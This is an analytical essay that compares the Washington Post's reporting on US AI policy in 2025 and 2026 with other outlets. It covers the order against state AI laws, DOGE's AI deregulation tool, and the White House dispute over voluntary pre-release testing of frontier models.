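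Hall was the only legal critic the Post quoted, and his organization opposes the policy, but lawyers elsewhere described similar limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* that the order would not have the force of law and would do nothing until agencies acted on it. A state law would stay in force unless a court blocked it or Congress overrode it. The commerce argument also became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork from other states.

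The Post explained the political background well, but it understated the Senate's opposition to an earlier attempt to block state AI laws through Congress. It wrote that a split among Senate Republicans had killed the attempt, although in the end senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Post also reported that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, opposed Trump's new idea of adding a ban on such laws to the annual defense bill. DeSantis called that "an insult to voters".

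Transformer had the more informative account of where the legal argument came from. It pointed out that the draft's commerce provision closely resembled an idea the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. This is stronger evidence of industry influence than anything in the Post's 2024 report, because the argument is specific and the firm published its version only two months before the draft. However, it doesn't show who put the idea into the draft.

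Congress left the ban out of the defense bill. On December 8, Trump said he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). He signed it on December 11. The signed order kept the parts that the Post had led with. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the litigation task force, and the Justice Department created it in January 2026.

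The signed order also kept the threat to broadband money. The Post had written that the commerce secretary would withhold "federal funding for broadband internet" from states with offending laws. The order applies more narrowly, to what officials call non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks.

The signed order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The Post's article mentioned no such exceptions, though it reported that both parties were increasingly worried about harm to children and the electricity used by data centers.

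### DOGE's deregulation tool

In late July 2025 the Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led until May, was already using an AI tool to choose federal regulations for removal. Hannah Natanson and colleagues wrote the article, according to *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025), a blog post that reproduces part of it. They drew on a DOGE slide presentation dated July 1 and four government officials. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes their findings at length.

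DOGE called the system the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". It would analyze about 200,000 regulations and identify those no longer required by law. According to the slides, about 100,000 could be eliminated, based mostly on the tool's analysis with some staff feedback. The deadline was January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The slides projected savings of trillions of dollars.

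According to the slides, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations in less than two weeks. Three people who worked at HUD confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000, and had suggested edits or deletions. That is good evidence that HUD used such a tool, but it doesn't quite confirm the number in the slides, which counted sections rather than lines. The claim that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also came from the slides, and the people who made them had an obvious reason to make the tool look successful.

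A "decision" by DOGE's AI tool does not itself repeal a regulation. An agency usually has to publish a proposed repeal, take public comments and justify the result, and a court can reverse it. One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, and TechSpot put the complaint in its headline, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. A White House spokesperson said that the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

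Government records later supported the core of the story. The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained a presentation given at HUD on a tool called SweetREX, named for the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. FedScoop reported that the documents described eliminating a regulation as "the default case" for HUD's legal and policy staff. SweetREX was probably the tool the Post had described, or one closely related to it. The government came nowhere near the larger goal of eliminating half of federal regulations by the anniversary. The head of its personnel office had already said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

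### The 2026 Pulitzer Prize

The Post won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for Public Service, but none of the 15 winning works that The Pulitzer Prizes list is about AI policy. They do not include the Post's stories on the deregulation tool, the Action Plan or the order against state laws.

Several of the winning articles describe officials using AI. On February 8, 2025, the Post reported that DOGE was feeding government records into AI tools to find unwanted programs and jobs it could automate. Two employees described such work on the Education Department's finances. The claim that the "end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines" came from one unnamed official who was watching DOGE, and is that person's interpretation of its aims. In a June article, a National Institutes of Health employee said that parts of the agency ran every grant through an AI tool to look for subjects the administration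 disliked, such as diversity programs and vaccine hesitancy.

Natanson's essay, another of the winning works, explains how she found so many sources inside the agencies. In February 2025 she posted her contact details on a Reddit forum for federal employees, and 1,169 current and former workers had contacted her on the encrypted app Signal by December. She asked for a photograph of each source's government ID before using them in a story. The ID confirmed where a source worked but couldn't confirm their account of what the agency was doing.

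## The fight over testing AI models before release, 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent a year removing federal rules on AI, began to consider testing new models before their public release. The reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in computer code. It had discovered more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Anthropic refused to release Mythos publicly, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also excelled at finding weaknesses in older software, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*.

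The Post covered the White House's response in two articles that May, one on which agency should do the testing and one on how Trump came to cancel an executive order on the day he was due to sign it.

### Commerce or the spy agencies

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had a head start. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By that Friday, the announcement had disappeared from the government's website.

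The Post described the conflict behind this the following Monday, May 11, in an article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway than Commerce*. They reported that the administration was "sharply split" over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large testing center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials opposed the plan. One person called the contest a "knife fight", a phrase that other outlets soon repeated.

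MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) reposts a summary that quotes much of the article. Some people at Commerce argued that CAISI was better placed to test the models because it had already built an evaluation system and hired specialists. The Post's reporters wrote that moving the tests to the intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of security risks, since Commerce under Trump had favored industry. Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be voluntary, and one source said some people in the intelligence community wanted it to be mandatory.

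The Post attributed its account of the split to two people who spoke anonymously because the proposal was not yet public. The article's opening does not indicate which side they were on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council aide, said on the record that officials were "re-litigating everything on AI policy right now". Because he had left the government, his remark is better evidence of general confusion than of the proposal's details.

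Public statements also pointed to disagreement within the White House. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested testing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Within hours, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". That Friday, a lobbyist told Politico there was "no clarity" because White House factions disagreed, as Uren (2026) recounted in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*.

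The Post attributed the removal of CAISI's announcement to "sensitivity" at the White House. The Next Web later reported that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down without being given a reason. If so, the Post's explanation probably came from someone outside the center or was a staff member's guess.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the day after the Post's article that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking. He wanted Commerce to have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The Defense One article also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and foreign eavesdropping, was already testing Mythos. Its access to that model therefore did not depend on the proposed center.

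Uren reached a similar conclusion to Himes. He thought the government should use the intelligence agencies' cybersecurity expertise but should not let them control the whole process. AI companies also worry that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA does not specialize in those weapons.

It is less clear which agency the companies preferred. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, according to The Next Web. But Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cited one person who said industry officials had pushed for the intelligence community to lead. The companies may have disagreed among themselves, or Commerce officials may have been defending their own agency.

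### The order Trump cancelled on May 21

On Thursday, May 21, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity when some executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. The Post's report is available in a reprint dated May 23, *Silicon override* (2026). Elon Musk and Meta disputed its description of calls to Trump.

The article's description of the draft is its best-supported part, because the Post had viewed a copy. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily show the government frontier models up to 90 days before public release. Agencies could then test the models for dangerous capabilities and prepare defenses before hackers or foreign adversaries could exploit them. The draft ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios published the draft, so readers could check these terms.

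Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) quoted the same clause against licensing in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, their analysis of the leaked draft. The Post's version differs only by one missing word and the reprint's British spelling. They pointed out that most of the draft was about the government's own defenses, such as stronger federal networks and more cybersecurity hiring. The section on testing would let a developer ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The NSA would lead the classified process that set the threshold. Selected "trusted partners" could also get early access to help find and fix vulnerabilities.

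David Sacks, who had by then left his formal White House role as AI adviser, raised objections with Trump. He and other technology leaders warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, with companies needing government approval before each release. Sacks also argued that reviews could slow innovation, cause the United States to lose its lead over China, and delay small updates to existing models, and that a future administration could abuse the reviews.

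White House officials who had helped draft the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not be delayed, and that the order would not bind future administrations. Their point about updates answers the objection if they read their own draft correctly. The point about future administrations is weaker, because a later president could keep the testing system and make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one.

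They also accepted that a 90-day window had a drawback, because a company that took part would release its model later than one that did not. It was uncertain whether CAISI could handle the work. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies had released six models. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models so far ahead of release.

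The Post's account of the calls to Trump is much shakier than its account of the draft. It reports that "eleventh-hour phone calls" with industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. It names Musk and Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg among the leaders who spoke with him, and reports that they warned him about the vetting system. The Post's sources for this are three unnamed people.

One of those people says Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking with Sacks and other industry leaders. The same person says Trump spoke by phone that afternoon with Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives before telling his staff that the order could not go ahead.

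By then Trump had already announced the cancellation. The Post reported that he made the announcement hours before the ceremony, which was due that afternoon, and Cai and colleagues reported that he spoke to journalists about it on Thursday morning. Calls later that afternoon could not have persuaded him to make that announcement. They might have turned a short postponement into a longer one, which would fit what he reportedly told his staff afterwards, but that is a smaller claim than the one in the article's opening.

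Musk wrote on X that the report was "false" and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", as Pigman (2026) reported for AFP in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Both had a reason to avoid blame for stopping a security measure, but the timing they gave is consistent with the body of the Post's article. Musk also said he did not know what was in the order, which is harder to reconcile with the Post's report that he was among those who warned Trump about it, regardless of when they spoke.

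The Post added Musk's reply after publication, next to its description of the afternoon calls, and made clear that his comments had come later. This was more open than the unannounced change to its 2025 editorial on the White House ballroom. But the reprint still opens by crediting the calls with helping to persuade Trump, and Musk's reply does not appear until the sixth paragraph. The reprint omits Meta's denial, though the Post may have added it to a later version.

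In Politico's account, published that evening, officials had briefed Sacks on the order that week and believed he would support it. According to a senior White House official, Sacks began raising concerns on Wednesday night, then called Trump the next morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". The Post gave a similar account of the briefing, reporting that Sacks had told the drafters he could live with the order, although he wanted a shorter window for sharing models.

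Cai and colleagues described obstacles other than Sacks, though they did not name Musk or Zuckerberg. Industry officials had pushed to cut the window from 90 days to 14. Four people also said the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice.

Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its unnamed sources said their influence came partly through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Semafor did not say when any conversations took place, so its report supports the Post on who opposed the order, but not on whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he decided. That support is weaker if the two outlets relied on some of the same sources.

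All three accounts describe Sacks and others in the technology industry objecting to the order before Trump dropped it, so Sacks's role is well supported. It is still disputed whether Musk or Zuckerberg changed Trump's mind. Trump may not have needed much persuading, since one source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said he "just hates regulation".

The Post concluded that the episode showed the "immense influence" of Silicon Valley leaders. That is reasonable about Sacks, even without the disputed calls. But Politico and Semafor both reported that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united.

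### The order Trump signed on June 2

The Post's article ended with the view of one unnamed federal official that the order was "not dead" and would probably return in some form. Within two weeks, on June 2, Trump signed a new version. The official's forecast was a better guide than AFP's report that the administration had no timeline for producing a plan, though it came from a single source. The Post sensibly did not predict what the new order would contain.

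The signed order kept the system voluntary but shortened the review period to at most 30 days. One source credited Sacks with securing the shorter period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. This fits the Post's earlier report that he had asked the drafters to shorten it. The new limit was still about twice the 14 days industry officials had wanted.

Axios also reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. The May draft already contained that language, so it was not added during the final negotiations. They may have secured it earlier or pushed to keep it.

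The June order did not clearly settle the dispute over who should test models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and White House officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They would also decide which models counted as "covered". In the May draft, the NSA was to lead that process, and a readout shared with industry officials gave it the final say on which models were covered. The June order assigned no role to the National Security Council, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

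### The August framework and the September accord

Other news organizations and an advocacy group's lawsuit supplied much of what the public learned about the testing system after June. On August 3 the White House said it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Four days later, many details were still confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

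The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. The government gave the group 132 pages of records. The commentator Gary Marcus, who saw the records, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed.

Marcus wrote that the secret framework was for evaluating which frontier models "can be released". That sounds like licensing, which the June order expressly did not authorize. But without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether companies feel free to release a model before the government has finished evaluating it. Sacks had warned in May of this kind of pressure to wait. Outsiders also cannot check how much of the testing described in the Post's leaked draft survived.

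On September 29 the White House presented another executive order and an industry accord. At the presentation, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles. In that respect the accord continued the approach of Biden's 2023 pledges, even though Trump had repealed Biden's order.

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Washington Examiner). In May, the national cyber director had wanted to put the testing center in the office Clayton leads. Clayton's appointment to lead the group gave the intelligence side a more prominent place in AI policy, but that role does not necessarily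 include running the tests.

### CAISSI and the White House

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the June order. CNN reported that CAISI could not meet with other agencies either.

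CNN's sources described much the same disagreement that the Post had reported in May. Some officials wanted the NSA to do the testing. Others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. There was also talk of moving CAISI to another department or into the White House. CAISI was small for the task, with about 30 employees and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

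Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, with no public explanation, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. By September the Commerce Department was also at odds with the White House's technology policy office, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

That autumn the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the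 White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, or around April. If the official was right, Lutnick had already offered Cairncross a role in running the Commerce center by the time the Post reported that Cairncross's office wanted a new one elsewhere, which complicates the Post's account of two rival camps. But the official worked for the department that was about to lose the staff, and may have wanted the move to look like Lutnick's own idea.

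On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline of PBS's version, *AP sources* (2026), noted concerns about the center's independence. According to another copy, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that Congress had not written the center's responsibilities into law, which left the administration largely free to change them without a vote.
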